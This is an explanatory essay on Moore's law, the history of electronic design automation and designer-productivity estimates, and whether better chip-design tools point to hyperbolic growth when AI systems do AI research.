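# Chip Design Software, Moore's Law and AI Research: Do Better Research Tools Produce Hyperbolic Growth?

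## What are Moore's law, chip design software and hyperbolic growth?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a leading chip doubles about every two years. Chip design software, also called electronic design automation (EDA), simulates, generates, lays out and checks chip designs. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

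Engineers have used computers to design chips for over half a century, and computers run on chips, so each generation of computers helped design the next. Chip density grew at a roughly constant exponential rate for decades, even though this feedback loop could in theory have made the growth rate keep rising. People trying to predict what will happen when AI systems do AI research want to know why.

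### Transistors, chips and Moore's law

A transistor is a very small electrical switch with no moving parts. A signal at its input controls whether current can flow through it, and engineers use the two states, on and off, to represent the digits 1 and 0. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, a circuit whose output depends on its inputs by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for instance, outputs a 1 only if both inputs are 1. Two gates together can add a pair of one-digit binary numbers, with one gate producing the sum and the other the digit to carry, and a few hundred can add the long numbers that a computer handles.

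An integrated circuit, or chip, combines transistors and wires in one flat piece of silicon. Much of its appeal is economic. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the cost of making a chip historically depended very little on the number of components on it. A factory that could fit twice as many transistors on the same piece of silicon could therefore make each one for about half the cost.

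Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, looked for the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). A chip with too few components leaves the customer paying for nearly empty silicon, but adding too many causes more chips to come out of the factory faulty. In 1965 the best number was about 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He based this forecast on only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*. In 1975 he lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years, which is the version people usually mean today. Carver Mead, a pioneer of chip design methods, coined the name "Moore's law".

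Moore's law describes what the chip industry achieved, not a law of physics. It was also to some extent a target, since companies came to treat the next doubling as a deadline. The doublings came mostly from new generations of manufacturing process, called technology nodes, each of which has historically about doubled transistor density.

Doubling every two years means growing by about 41 percent a year. Over fifty years, that adds up to 25 doublings, or growth by a factor of more than 30 million. A 1995 Intel Pentium had nearly five million transistors. AMD's recent MI455X processor has 320 billion, though they are spread across 12 pieces of silicon in a single package. The pace has varied, and it has slowed in recent years.

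### How engineers make a chip

Making a chip involves design and fabrication. Design is mostly intellectual work, in which people use EDA software to work out what the circuit should be. Fabrication is mostly physical work, and it needs factories that can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build.

A project begins with the *specification*, in which the team decides what the chip has to do in its product, how fast it should run, how much power it may draw and how much silicon it may occupy. People make these choices, but they use software to estimate things like how much a larger on-chip memory would help.

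In *logic design*, engineers describe the chip's behaviour in a hardware description language, which looks much like a programming language. An engineer might write that, at every tick of the chip's clock, one storage cell takes the sum of the values in two others. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), an industry guide, reports that most of the engineering hours in a project go into writing and checking this description. But a team usually writes only 20 to 30 percent of it from scratch. The rest consists of ready-made blocks that design firms reuse from earlier chips or license from other companies.

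The next step is *simulation*, in which software runs the described chip on ordinary computers before any physical chip exists, feeds it inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. Large designs need tens of thousands of test cases, and running them all once can take thousands of processor-core hours.

In *synthesis*, software translates the description into logic gates. It turns the engineer's one line about a sum into a circuit of perhaps several hundred gates and a list of the connections between them. The engineer states how fast the circuit must be, and the program looks for a small arrangement of gates that is fast enough.

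In *placement and routing*, software gives each gate a position on the silicon and then works out the path of each wire. People still guide the work, for example by reserving areas for the main blocks. Gates that constantly exchange signals should be placed close together, because signals take time to travel along wires. On advanced chips, this delay is longer than the time the transistors take to switch.

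*Verification* means checking before manufacture that a chip design does what it should. It continues throughout the design process, and much of it is simulation. In formal verification, software proves mathematically that the design has some property for every possible input, which test cases alone cannot establish. This method struggles with large circuits, so engineers use it on selected blocks and rely on simulation for the chip as a whole. Final checks cover timing, power and the factory's rules about what it can print. Software runs the tests and proofs, while people decide what to test and track down the errors. Wong and colleagues put verification at up to 70 percent of the total effort in some projects.

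After the last checks, the design team sends the layout to the factory as a file of several gigabytes, and *mask making* begins. Specialised machines use the file to make photomasks, transparent plates that each carry the pattern for a layer of the chip. Design teams are so cautious because a full set of masks for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars, and an error found later can mean new masks and months of delay.

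*Fabrication* turns the patterns into circuits. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) describes how a factory makes one layer. Machines deposit a thin film of material on a silicon disc, called a wafer, and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. They shine light through the mask to print the pattern in the coating, then etch that pattern into the film below. The factory flattens the surface and starts on the next layer. A finished chip may have dozens of layers, and a wafer takes three to four months to process. Workers and machines then cut it into separate chips, test them and put them in protective packages.

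Around 1970, people did nearly all chip design work by hand. Engineers drew layouts on graph paper, and technicians cut the shapes out of red plastic film with craft knives, where one slip could ruin weeks of work. A camera then shrank the result up to a hundredfold to make the mask. To check a layout, people pinned large plots of it to a wall or spread them on a light table and looked for mistakes, according to Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* (2002).

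Software took over chip design from the lowest level up. In the early 1970s, engineers used it to store and edit the mask patterns, because these contained the most shapes. They also began to simulate small circuits with Spice, a program from the University of California, Berkeley. Software for placement and routing followed in the 1980s, and commercial synthesis tools appeared in the second half of that decade. Demand for computing grew along with the tools, and at one point Texas Instruments kept an entire IBM mainframe busy with chip simulations alone. Moore had suggested in his 1965 article that "design automation procedures" might one day turn a logic diagram into a finished circuit without special engineering.

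### Four kinds of growth

Progress can "accelerate" in absolute or percentage terms. Under steady exponential growth, the number of transistors added each year keeps rising, so Moore's law was always an acceleration in absolute terms. The argument about AI concerns the percentage growth rate, or equivalently, the time each doubling takes. Every quantity in the table takes two years to double for the first time.

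| Kind of growth | Rule | Years for each successive doubling | Reaches infinity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds the same amount every year | 2, 4, 8, 16 … | Never |
| Exponential | Adds the same percentage every year | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | Never |
| Super-exponential | The percentage rate keeps rising | For example 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 … | Only in some cases |
| Hyperbolic | The rate rises so fast that all the doublings fit into a finite time | For example 2, 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 … | Yes, here after 10 years |

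In the hyperbolic row, each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings fit into ten years because each one takes a fifth of the time that remains. The first takes two of the ten years, the second takes 1.6 of the remaining eight, and the third takes 1.28 of the remaining 6.4. The total gets closer to ten years with each doubling but never passes it.

The difference from Moore's law would look modest at first. A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in ten years, while the accelerating one takes 6.7 years to grow that much. But after 8.9 years, the accelerating quantity has grown about a thousandfold and the steady one only 22-fold. The accelerating quantity passes a millionfold about six weeks before the end of the ten years, and a billionfold in the last five days.

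Hyperbolic growth is one kind of super-exponential growth, a class that also includes curves that never reach infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, emphasises this distinction. The super-exponential row in the table is an example of a curve that never reaches infinity. Its first doubling takes two years, and the next ones take a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on. These times shrink faster at first than those in the hyperbolic row, but later they shrink too slowly, so their sum grows without limit. After ten years the quantity would have doubled 82 times, which is finite but so large that the distinction would matter little to people living through it.

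No real quantity becomes infinite, so a real process must stop following a hyperbolic curve before the curve reaches infinity. Suppose that each generation of chips has to exist before it can help design the next. On the ten-year schedule, the eleventh doubling would have to take about two and a half months. A wafer now needs three to four months in the factory, not counting design time. Unless fabrication also became faster, growth would fall behind the formula more than a year before the formula reaches infinity.

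Human population is the best-known example of something that stopped growing hyperbolically. According to ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013), each doubling during the second millennium took half as long as the one before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic formula to the historical record. Lecture slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute show that the fit was good. The formula gave an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth slowed decades before that date.

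Such curves are still useful, because what matters in practice is how far a quantity rises before something stops it. Exponential growth in nature also ends, usually by levelling off as it nears some limit, yet people still use exponential formulas to describe it. Forethought's analysis makes the same point about hyperbolic curves, which may describe an enormous increase even if they hold only for a short time. In the ten-year example, a process that left the curve after nine years would already have grown more than a thousandfold.

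### Why people ask

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since design is an intellectual activity. It could therefore build a still better machine, and Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

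Good wrote in the same year as Moore, and twenty years later the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff combined their ideas. If the researchers who improve chips were programs running on those chips, each doubling of chip speed would double the researchers' speed, and the next doubling would take half as long.

Computers have helped to design better computers since the early 1970s, but the doubling time in Moore's law did not keep getting shorter. This may be evidence against explosive growth in general, because the industry had ever better tools for improving itself and they only helped it to keep up the old pace. Or it may have little bearing on AI, because the tools' users were still human, and their number and speed did not double with each new chip. Which reading is closer to the truth matters a good deal, because AI systems now do a growing part of the work of building their successors.

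## How much more could each chip designer do with better software?

The chip industry itself estimates that a designer in 2009 produced at least 250 times as many logic gates per year as a designer in 1990. Most of this gain came from reusing existing blocks of circuitry. Software in the narrow sense accounts for a factor of about five, although its effect is hard to separate from the rest. It may well have made a bigger difference in the 1980s.

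### What each tool replaced

Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had 2,300 transistors. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Chip Hall of Fame Intel 4004 Microprocessor*, Federico Faggin worked 70 to 80 hours a week on its design while Masatoshi Shima, an engineer from the calculator company that had ordered it, checked the logic. Shima also checked the layout and the hand-cut film for the masks. EEJournal reports that they had working samples of the 4004 and its three companion chips after nine months.

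Chips soon became too large to design this way. Lattin (1979), in *VLSI Design Methodology*, reported that a layout designer finished five to ten transistors a day, including the time to draw, check and correct them. That range included designers who already drew on a screen, so moving the drawing to a computer had not solved the problem. Lattin, who worked at Intel, expected chips with more than 100,000 transistors by 1982. With 1979 methods, a chip of that size would take 60 person-years to lay out and another 60 to debug.

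Lattin proposed drawing fewer transistors and copying each one more often. In Intel's 8080 processor of 1974, people had drawn nearly every transistor separately. For the 8086 of 1978, they drew about 6,600 and copied them in regular patterns to fill 29,000 positions. Lattin calculated that if each drawn transistor could appear 10 to 20 times, the 60 person-years of layout would shrink to five.

Simulation replaced work that engineers had done with pencil and paper. Spice calculates the voltages in a circuit from moment to moment, which is accurate but slow, and Intel's engineers could use it only for circuits of up to a few hundred transistors. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) describes Intel's next attempts. In the mid-1970s, the company built a faster simulator that treated the 8086 as a network of standard gates.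 This failed because the chip's designers had used clever circuits that did not behave like standard gates, and the program gave them too many irrelevant warnings. For a companion chip in 1978, engineers instead wrote an ordinary Fortran program that imitated the chip's behaviour. By the next processor, the 80286, they were writing the program first and translating it into circuit diagrams by hand.

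IBM took several of these steps before the rest of the industry. By 1966, its engineers were entering circuit designs on graphical displays and using software to turn them into mask patterns, according to the Computer History Museum's *Computer Aided Design Tools Developed for ICs*. The IBM 3081 mainframe was the company's first product to rely on simulation to check its logic. *EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) reports that simulation caught 84 percent of the logic errors before IBM built the hardware. By 2000, the standard was to catch more than 96 percent.

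Intel first used automatic placement and routing in a processor with the 386 (1985). Intel had scheduled 50 person-years to design the chip, which had 285,000 transistors, and the project was running late, according to *Reverse engineering standard cell logic in the Intel 386 processor* (2024). The team decided to let software lay out part of the chip. This was risky because a layout that wasted too much space would have made the chip too large to manufacture, but the project finished ahead of schedule.

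The placement program used simulated annealing, which moves gates at random and keeps the moves that shorten the wires. Early on, it also accepts some moves that lengthen them, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre arrangement. The method needed a lot of computing, which Intel had on an IBM mainframe. It also needed a library of standard cells, ready-drawn gates of equal height that software can line up in rows. When Intel later tried to agree on one library for the whole company, every project group wanted its own cells.

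Logic synthesis let designers describe a circuit in writing instead of drawing it. Intel's 486 of 1989 had 1.2 million transistors, over four times as many as the 386, and about 100 people designed it. Gelsinger and colleagues recall that managers considered hiring many more but doubted that they could afford, find, train and manage them. Intel instead developed its own hardware description language and connected it to synthesis software from graduate students at Berkeley. Software then turned written descriptions of the chip's control logic into layout. People still drew the parts that do the arithmetic, because drawing them by hand made them denser and faster.

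In the 1990s, companies increasingly built chips from ready-made blocks. By 1999, a single Intel processor required more than 100 software tools, according to *Designing for Success* (Spirakis, 1999). In the early 2000s, tool vendors combined separate programs into suites for layout and verification. Formal verification had by then eliminated some tasks. On the Pentium, software proved that hand-drawn circuits matched their written description, so engineers no longer had to write test cases to confirm it. But the work of simulating the whole processor grew faster than the processor itself.

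Intel generally automated whichever task had become most painful, and each success exposed another task that people still did by hand. After Intel had automated the design of the control logic with synthesis, for instance, the slowest part of designing the Pentium was laying out its arithmetic circuits.

### The industry's estimate

The best-known attempt to put a number on all this is the Design Cost Model in the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2009), a forecast that the chip industry used to coordinate its research. The working group on design asked the market research firm Gartner/Dataquest to measure designer productivity and to estimate how much each major innovation had raised it. The model then calculates the cost of labour for a chip:

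**labour cost = cost of a designer for one year × gates on the chip ÷ gates per designer per year**

A second formula of the same form gives the cost of the designers' software, and adding the two costs gives the hardware design cost. Both formulas divide by productivity, so doubling productivity halves the cost of designing a given chip.

Gartner/Dataquest put productivity at 4,000 gates per designer per year in 1990, when designing chips from a hardware description language was becoming established. The ITRS table lists later developments.

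| Year | Innovation | Gain in productivity | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | – | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Design teams do their own automatic placement and routing | 38.9% | 5,550 |
| 1995 | "Tall-thin" engineers, who take a block from description to layout | 63.6% | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks (2,500 to 74,999 gates) | 340% | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks (75,000 to 1 million gates) | 38.9% | 56,000 |
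| 2001 | Integrated software suite from synthesis to layout | 63.6% | 91,000 |
| 2003 | Integrated verification suite | 37.5% | 125,000 |
| 2005 | Modelling hardware and software together, before detailed logic design | 60% | 200,000 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks (over 1 million gates) | 200% | 600,000 |
| 2009 | Many identical processor cores on one chip | 100% | 1,200,000 |

The gains in the table multiply together, raising productivity 300-fold overall. A gain of 340 percent, for example, means 4.4 times as many gates per designer. ITRS also reported that the number of designers per million gates fell from 250 in 1990 to one in 2009. This implies a 250-fold gain, which is smaller because ITRS rounded the last figure up from 0.83.

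The example in the 2009 edition is a chip with 31.6 million gates for a portable consumer device. Designing it takes about 32 designer-years at one designer-year per million gates, but would take 7,900 at the 1990 rate of 250 designer-years per million gates. ITRS put the hardware design cost at $15.7 million, or about half a million dollars per designer-year including overheads and software. It estimated that the same design would have cost around $1.8 billion without the innovations of 1993 to 2007.

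That is 115 times the actual cost, not 250 times, partly because the calculation keeps the doubling that ITRS credited to identical cores in 2009. At the full 7,900 designer-years, the cost would have been nearly $4 billion. But no company would have paid either sum to design a chip for a portable device. It would have designed a much simpler chip, as ITRS pointed out, so the difference is better read as a measure of how much more complex an affordable chip had become than as money the industry saved.

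Designing the hardware was also only part of the job by then. ITRS estimated that writing the chip's software cost another $29.6 million, and software had cost more than hardware design since 2007.

### How much of the gain came from tools?

Four of the nine innovations in the table involve using the same circuit more than once, either by reusing small, large or very large blocks or by repeating identical cores. Together they multiply productivity by about 37. The four that are clearly software (placement and routing, the two integrated suites and the early modelling of whole systems) multiply it by five, or about 9 percent a year over 19 years. The remaining factor of 1.6 comes from engineers who could handle a block from start to finish.

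The average of 1.2 million gates a year per designer depends heavily on reuse. It counts every gate on the finished chip, including those in a million-gate block that someone else designed years earlier. At that rate, one designer would get through the 4004's entire transistor count in about an hour, but nobody could design a new processor that quickly, even a very small one.

One could reasonably credit software with more than this. A company can move an old block to a new technology node much more easily if it has a written description of the block, because synthesis software can turn that description into a new circuit and layout. Without synthesis, engineers would have had to redraw much of what they reused. Gelsinger and colleagues make a similar point about the 486, where the gain depended on having a suitable kind of transistor circuit, a hardware description language and synthesis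 software together. They think none of these would have transformed productivity alone. When innovations depend on each other like this, dividing the credit between them is partly a matter of choice.

People also had to learn to use the tools. Layout designers on the Pentium had a new editor that let them work with symbols, but out of habit they kept drawing individual shapes. Some basic training and a few additional tools tripled their productivity within weeks. A table that gives each innovation a single date and percentage cannot account for this learning.

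The table also starts too late to include some of the most important software. Lattin's forecast of 120 person-years for 100,000 transistors is about 830 transistors per person-year, or roughly 200 gates if a gate has four transistors, as ITRS assumes. The schedule for the 386 implies about 1,400 gates per person-year. Gartner/Dataquest's figure for 1990 was 4,000, around 20 times Lattin's.

These three numbers measure slightly different work. Lattin was describing layout and debugging by hand, and the 386 inherited some of its blocks from the 80286. But growth between 1979 and 1990 was about 31 percent a year. During that period, automatic layout and synthesis were replacing hand work, and the trade in ready-made blocks had hardly begun. So the factor of five probably understates how much software helped designers over the longer run.

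### Are the figures reliable?

ITRS stated in 2009 that designer productivity had grown by an average of 39.6 percent a year since 1990, but its own endpoints imply slower growth. A fall from 250 designers per million gates to one over 19 years means that productivity grew about 34 percent a year, and the 300-fold rise in the table works out to 35 percent. Someone probably forgot to update the number, because the 2003 edition had already given 39.6 percent for 1990 to 2003. That edition's endpoints did not support the number either, since they imply about 30 percent. The 2011 edition lowered the average to 31.2 percent, which matches its table.

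The correction changes the comparison with Moore's law. At Moore's law's rate of 41 percent a year, transistor counts grow about 720-fold in 19 years. If each designer's productivity had grown 39.6 percent a year, designers would almost have kept up. With a rise of only 250-fold to 300-fold, they fell behind, and a chip that followed Moore's law would have needed two to three times as many designers in 2009 as in 1990.

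The individual gains look more like expert judgements than measurements. Two pairs of unrelated innovations have identical values, 38.9 percent in one case and 63.6 percent in the other. The 2003 edition forecast gains of 60 percent in 2005 and 200 percent in 2007, and in 2009 ITRS reported exactly the same figures as past gains. ITRS originally assigned the 37.5 percent gain for 2003 to an "intelligent testbench", a program that would divide up the work of verification automatically. By 2009, it had assigned that gain to a more ordinary verification suite and moved the intelligent testbench to 2011, also with a gain of 37.5 percent. Two years later, it moved the testbench to 2012.

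The hypothetical costs aren't independent evidence either, because ITRS calculated them from the gains it had assumed. In the 2011 edition, the example chip costs $25.7 million with the innovations and $7,708 million without them. The second number is 300 times the first, which is exactly the total gain in the table.

Estimates of designer productivity vary widely. A Japanese working group put it at 360,000 gates per designer per year in 1999 for new logic and 720,000 for reused logic, roughly 6 and 13 times Gartner/Dataquest's figure of 56,000. ITRS suggested in 2003 that the two groups had looked at different parts of the market, where designers customise their circuits to different degrees.

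However, projections by Sematech, an American industry research consortium, imply much lower productivity. Raghunathan's university lecture *Design Complexity and Need for EDA* reproduces them. For 1997, they put the design effort for a chip with 13 million logic transistors at 210 people for three years. That is about 5,000 gates per person per year, an eighth of the Gartner/Dataquest figure for the same year.

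So estimates for the late 1990s range from 5,000 to 720,000 gates a year. A high or low estimate does not by itself imply fast or slow growth, because a group that counted generously in 1999 presumably would have done so in 1990 too. Still, the 250-fold gain is at best a rough indication.

Some claims are larger still. SemiWiki, an industry site, reports that the number of transistors manufactured each year per electronic engineer has risen by five orders of magnitude since 1985, but this counts every copy of a chip, so the figure rises with sales even when nobody designs anything new. Kahng and Koushanfar's *Evolving EDA Beyond its E-Roots* credits design software with raising designers' productivity "by many orders of magnitude" over five decades. This is plausible if reuse counts as something the software made possible, since linking Lattin's 200 gates to the 1.2 million in 2009 would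 give a rise of nearly four orders of magnitude in 30 years.

### The design productivity gap

Engineers worried for decades that the number of transistors factories could make would grow faster than designers' ability to put them to use, a problem ITRS called the design productivity gap. Lattin had already described it in 1979, and Sematech later put the growth of chip complexity at 58 percent a year and the growth of designer productivity at 21 percent.

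At those rates, the number of people needed to design a leading chip doubles about every two and a half years. Sematech projected that the team would grow from 210 people in 1997 to 800 in 2002, and its cost from $90 million to $360 million. It expected the 2002 chip to have 130 million transistors and take 2,400 person-years to design. ITRS's example chip for 2009 was almost the same size, with 31.6 million gates, or about 126 million transistors, but it took 32 designer-years.

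Seven years of better tools cannot explain a difference that large. Sematech was probably thinking of chips made mostly of new logic, whereas ITRS was describing a chip assembled mainly from existing blocks. Companies coped with the gap in a similar way, filling much of the extra space with circuits that needed little new design, such as memory, licensed blocks and further copies of the same core. This kept design affordable, but the number of transistors on a chip therefore overstates how much new design went into it.

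ITRS calculated that productivity had to more than double with every technology node to stop design costs from growing exponentially. It called the cost of design the greatest threat to the continuation of its roadmap, and complained that companies invested far more in manufacturing processes than in design technology. Revenue figures fit this complaint, since sales of EDA software have equalled about 2 percent of chip sales for more than 25 years, according to SemiWiki, or around a seventh of what chip companies spend on research and development. Even so, the cost of the tools per transistor fell by about 30 percent a year. Chip companies gave tools a growing share of their research budgets during the 1980s, at the expense of labour and other costs, but the share has stayed about the same since.

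A different gap opened later, between the density each new node offered and the density chips achieved. Kahng and Koushanfar report that each node still offered about twice the density of the last, but the density of leading products grew only about 1.6-fold per node. After three nodes, a chip would be about four times as dense, when the manufacturing process would in principle allow eight. The shortfall was in the layouts, which no longer used all the available density, and hiring more designers would not necessarily have fixed it.

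### Old and new tools on the same designs

Estimates of gates per designer combine the effect of better software with the effects of everything else that changed. Kahng, Lee and Li (2016), in *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology*, isolated the software's effect by running four versions of a leading placement and routing program, released between 2010 and 2015, on the same three designs and comparing the layouts. The designs included an encryption circuit and a small processor.

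On a 45-nanometre process, the 2010 version used 13 percent more wire than the 2015 version, and its circuits drew 9 percent more power. The excess power was 6 percent for the 2012 version and 3 percent for the 2014 version, so power use fell steadily but slowly, by less than 2 percent a year. Computing time improved less regularly. The 2010 version needed 31 percent more than the 2015 version, but the 2012 version needed 90 percent more.

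These gains are far smaller than the 35 percent a year in the ITRS table, though the two do not measure the same thing. Kahng and colleagues measured the quality of the finished layout, not how many hours of engineers' time each version saved. They also covered only five years, long after the big step from hand to automatic layout, and warned that their test circuits were small. Still, theirs is the only one of these comparisons that holds the design fixed, and it suggests that a mature tool improves slowly when the task stays the same.

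When Kahng and colleagues moved one of the designs to a newer 28-nanometre process, the two later versions of the program could complete it, but the 2010 and 2012 versions could not, and each left more than 5,000 violations of the factory's rules. Much of the benefit of five years' work on the program was that it could handle the next technology node.

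## Was Moore's law really a steady exponential?

Moore's law was only approximately a steady exponential. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every year until the early 1970s and about every two years after that. New technology nodes came faster from the mid-1990s and more slowly after 2014. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time would keep shrinking, and it did not do so on any of the usual measures of chips. The only data that appear to show this pattern are records of computing going back to the nineteenth century, and they have other explanations.

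### From one year to two

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) explained why he expected progress to slow. The number of components on the most complex chips had doubled every year since 1959, a rise of about 65,000-fold. He attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips, a factor of 32 to finer lines, which fit more components into the same area, and the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer circuits and devices that wasted less of the silicon.

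The gains from this cleverness were about to run out, because a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, already packed its components almost as tightly as possible. Moore allowed for at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines had together given 640-fold growth in 16 years, or a doubling about every 21 months. His new forecast of a doubling every two years by the end of the decade therefore followed fairly directly from his figures.

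Moore predicted the new pace correctly, but it began earlier than he expected. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, recounts that charge-coupled memories failed because they were sensitive to natural background radiation, so the slowdown came almost at once. Mollick also counts computer-aided design as part of what Moore called cleverness. If so, the contribution from cleverness, which design software helped with most directly, ran out just as the software was spreading.

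The early trend was also less smooth than it looks. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968, and he later explained that it was hard to find any product from those years that came close to the limit of what factories could make. Robert Noyce, who co-founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in two popular articles in 1977 without this qualification. Mollick thinks this is how people came to believe in an unbroken trend. He sees "Moore's law" as several laws that replaced one another as the industry changed.

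In The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore attributes the often-quoted doubling time of 18 months to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. House reasoned that computers would improve faster than transistor counts because the transistors were also getting faster.

### Faster in the 1990s, slower since

Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, dates the later changes of pace by the arrival of new technology nodes. Each node shrank the smallest feature that a factory could print by about 30 percent, which halves the area of a transistor. A new node arrived about every three years from the 1970s to the mid-1990s, and about every two years from then until 2014. Annual growth in the transistor density that factories could offer therefore rose from 26 percent to 41 percent.

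This is the clearest acceleration in the history of the chip, and Flamm attributes it largely to planning. In the early 1990s, Sematech sponsored a roadmap meant to introduce new processes sooner and make American chip makers more competitive. A node needs new optics, materials and factory equipment from many companies, and the roadmap coordinated them so that everything would be ready together. Intel also had its own reason to hurry, because in 1991 it was three years behind the makers of memory chips. It caught up in 1997 by adopting a new node every two years while they still took three.

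However, the growth rate stepped up only once and then stayed where it was for nearly two decades.

The two-year cycle ended with Intel's 14-nanometre node in 2014. Intel's next node was due no earlier than late 2019, a gap of about five years. Its Taiwanese competitor TSMC was reportedly already making "10-nanometre" chips in early 2017, but many people in the industry considered that process only half a node ahead of Intel's 14-nanometre process.

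Chip makers have since kept transistor counts rising partly by putting several pieces of silicon in one package. AMD's MI455X has about 64,000 times as many transistors as the Pentium of 1995, which means the count doubled every 1.9 years, in line with Moore's law. But its 12 pieces of silicon average only about 27 billion transistors each, and by that count doubling took 2.5 years. Even this comparison is generous, because the Pentium was a processor for personal computers and the MI455X is a far more expensive one for data centres. Whether Moore's law still holds in 2026 therefore depends partly on whether a "chip" is the whole package or a single piece of silicon.

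### How much depends on the measure?

The number of transistors on a chip can rise because transistors shrink or because chips get bigger. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) separates the two by taking the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. Transistor counts roughly followed Moore's two forecasts, but density grew more slowly. The table compares these results with other measures, converting annual growth rates into doubling times.

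| Measure | Time to double | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, Fairchild and Intel | 14 months, later 25 months | Burg and Ausubel |
| Transistors per unit of area, same companies | 17 months until the early 1970s, then 33 months | Burg and Ausubel |
| Density of memory chips, late 1970s to mid-1990s | 26 months | Mollick |
| Density offered by new nodes | 3 years until the mid-1990s, then 2 years until 2014 | Flamm |
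| Transistors per dollar of Intel's manufacturing costs | About 4 years from 2002 to 2012 | Flamm |
| Speed of Intel desktop processors on integer benchmarks | 18 months in 1995–2000, 29 months in 2000–2004, 53 months in 2005–2012 | Flamm |

Growth in speed slowed the most. Until about 2004, smaller transistors also switched faster, so an old program ran faster on a new chip without any changes. Then heat caused clock speeds to stall at around 4 gigahertz, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip. This helps only when programmers can divide the work between cores, which is difficult for many programs. Heat later became a problem for these chips too, and researchers projected that by 2018 as much as half of a chip might have to stay switched off at any time. For the feedback loop between computers and chip design, speed may be a better measure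 than transistor counts, since it determines how long a simulation takes.

The cost of a transistor is harder to establish. If processing a given area of silicon always cost the same, a new node every two years would make transistors almost 30 percent cheaper each year. By Intel's figures, they became only 14 to 18 percent cheaper each year between 2002 and 2012, because processing costs rose and transistors shrank less than the node allowed. Companies that pay others to manufacture their chips, including Nvidia and AMD, complained that their costs were no longer falling as they used to. A Samsung manager said the cost per transistor had gone up at the 14-nanometre node.

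Economists disagree about prices as well. According to the official American price index, chips had almost stopped getting cheaper. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found this puzzling because processors were still improving quickly, and they argued that a change in Intel's pricing had distorted the index. Flamm studied Intel's prices with more detailed data on each chip and concluded that price declines really had slowed. He thinks estimates showing no slowdown probably left out chip characteristics that affect price.

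The acceleration of the 1990s also looks less impressive when measured by density in actual products. Kahng and colleagues date the shortfall in realised density to 2007. With a new node every two years, the realised gain of 1.6 times per node doubles density about every three years, the same rate as a full doubling per node at the old three-year pace.

The shortfall may have started even earlier. Intel's figures show the area per transistor falling by 38 percent at each node from 2002 to 2012, again a 1.6-fold gain in density. Flamm attributes the shortfall mainly to the increasingly complex wiring in processors. However, he finds it odd that the percentage is exactly the same for five nodes in a row, and suspects Intel took it from a long-run trend and not from its actual chips. The industry's 2013 roadmap called on designers to make up the equivalent of one whole node by about 2020 through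 better design alone.

### Did computing accelerate over a century?

Some people think the history of the chip is too short to show the real trend. The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed in 2001 that computing follows a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The investor Steve Jurvetson described a similar century-long curve in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009). He noted that engineers use computers to make better design software and factory-control programs, "and so the progress continues". He also thought the Great Depression and the world wars had made no meaningful difference to the curve. But in 2007 the economist William Nordhaus had measured computing speed over two centuries and found a major break around the Second World War.

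Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested several such curves. They used six series of data on storing, transmitting and processing information, with one series for performance and one for cost in each case. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century, and each includes only results that beat every earlier one. They fitted this formula:

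**performance in year t = (1 + s(a + bt))^(1/s)**

Here *a* and *b* set the level and speed of growth, and *s* sets the shape of the curve. As *s* approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. When *s* is negative, the doubling time falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, at which point the formula gives an infinite value. If *s* were −0.1, for example, the doubling time would fall by about 25 days each year.

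In all six series, the best-fitting value of *s* was negative by a statistically significant margin. Nagy and colleagues could therefore reject a constant growth rate, but their estimates of when the curves would reach infinity were too uncertain to be useful.

Besides the hyperbola, Nagy and colleagues tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a single date. With a penalty for extra parameters, the joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six series and the double exponential scored worse on four, but the differences were too small to show which curve was best. So growth that sped up once fits the data about as well as growth that kept speeding up. However, Nagy and colleagues doubt that the joined exponentials would predict well, because a trend that has changed once could easily change again.

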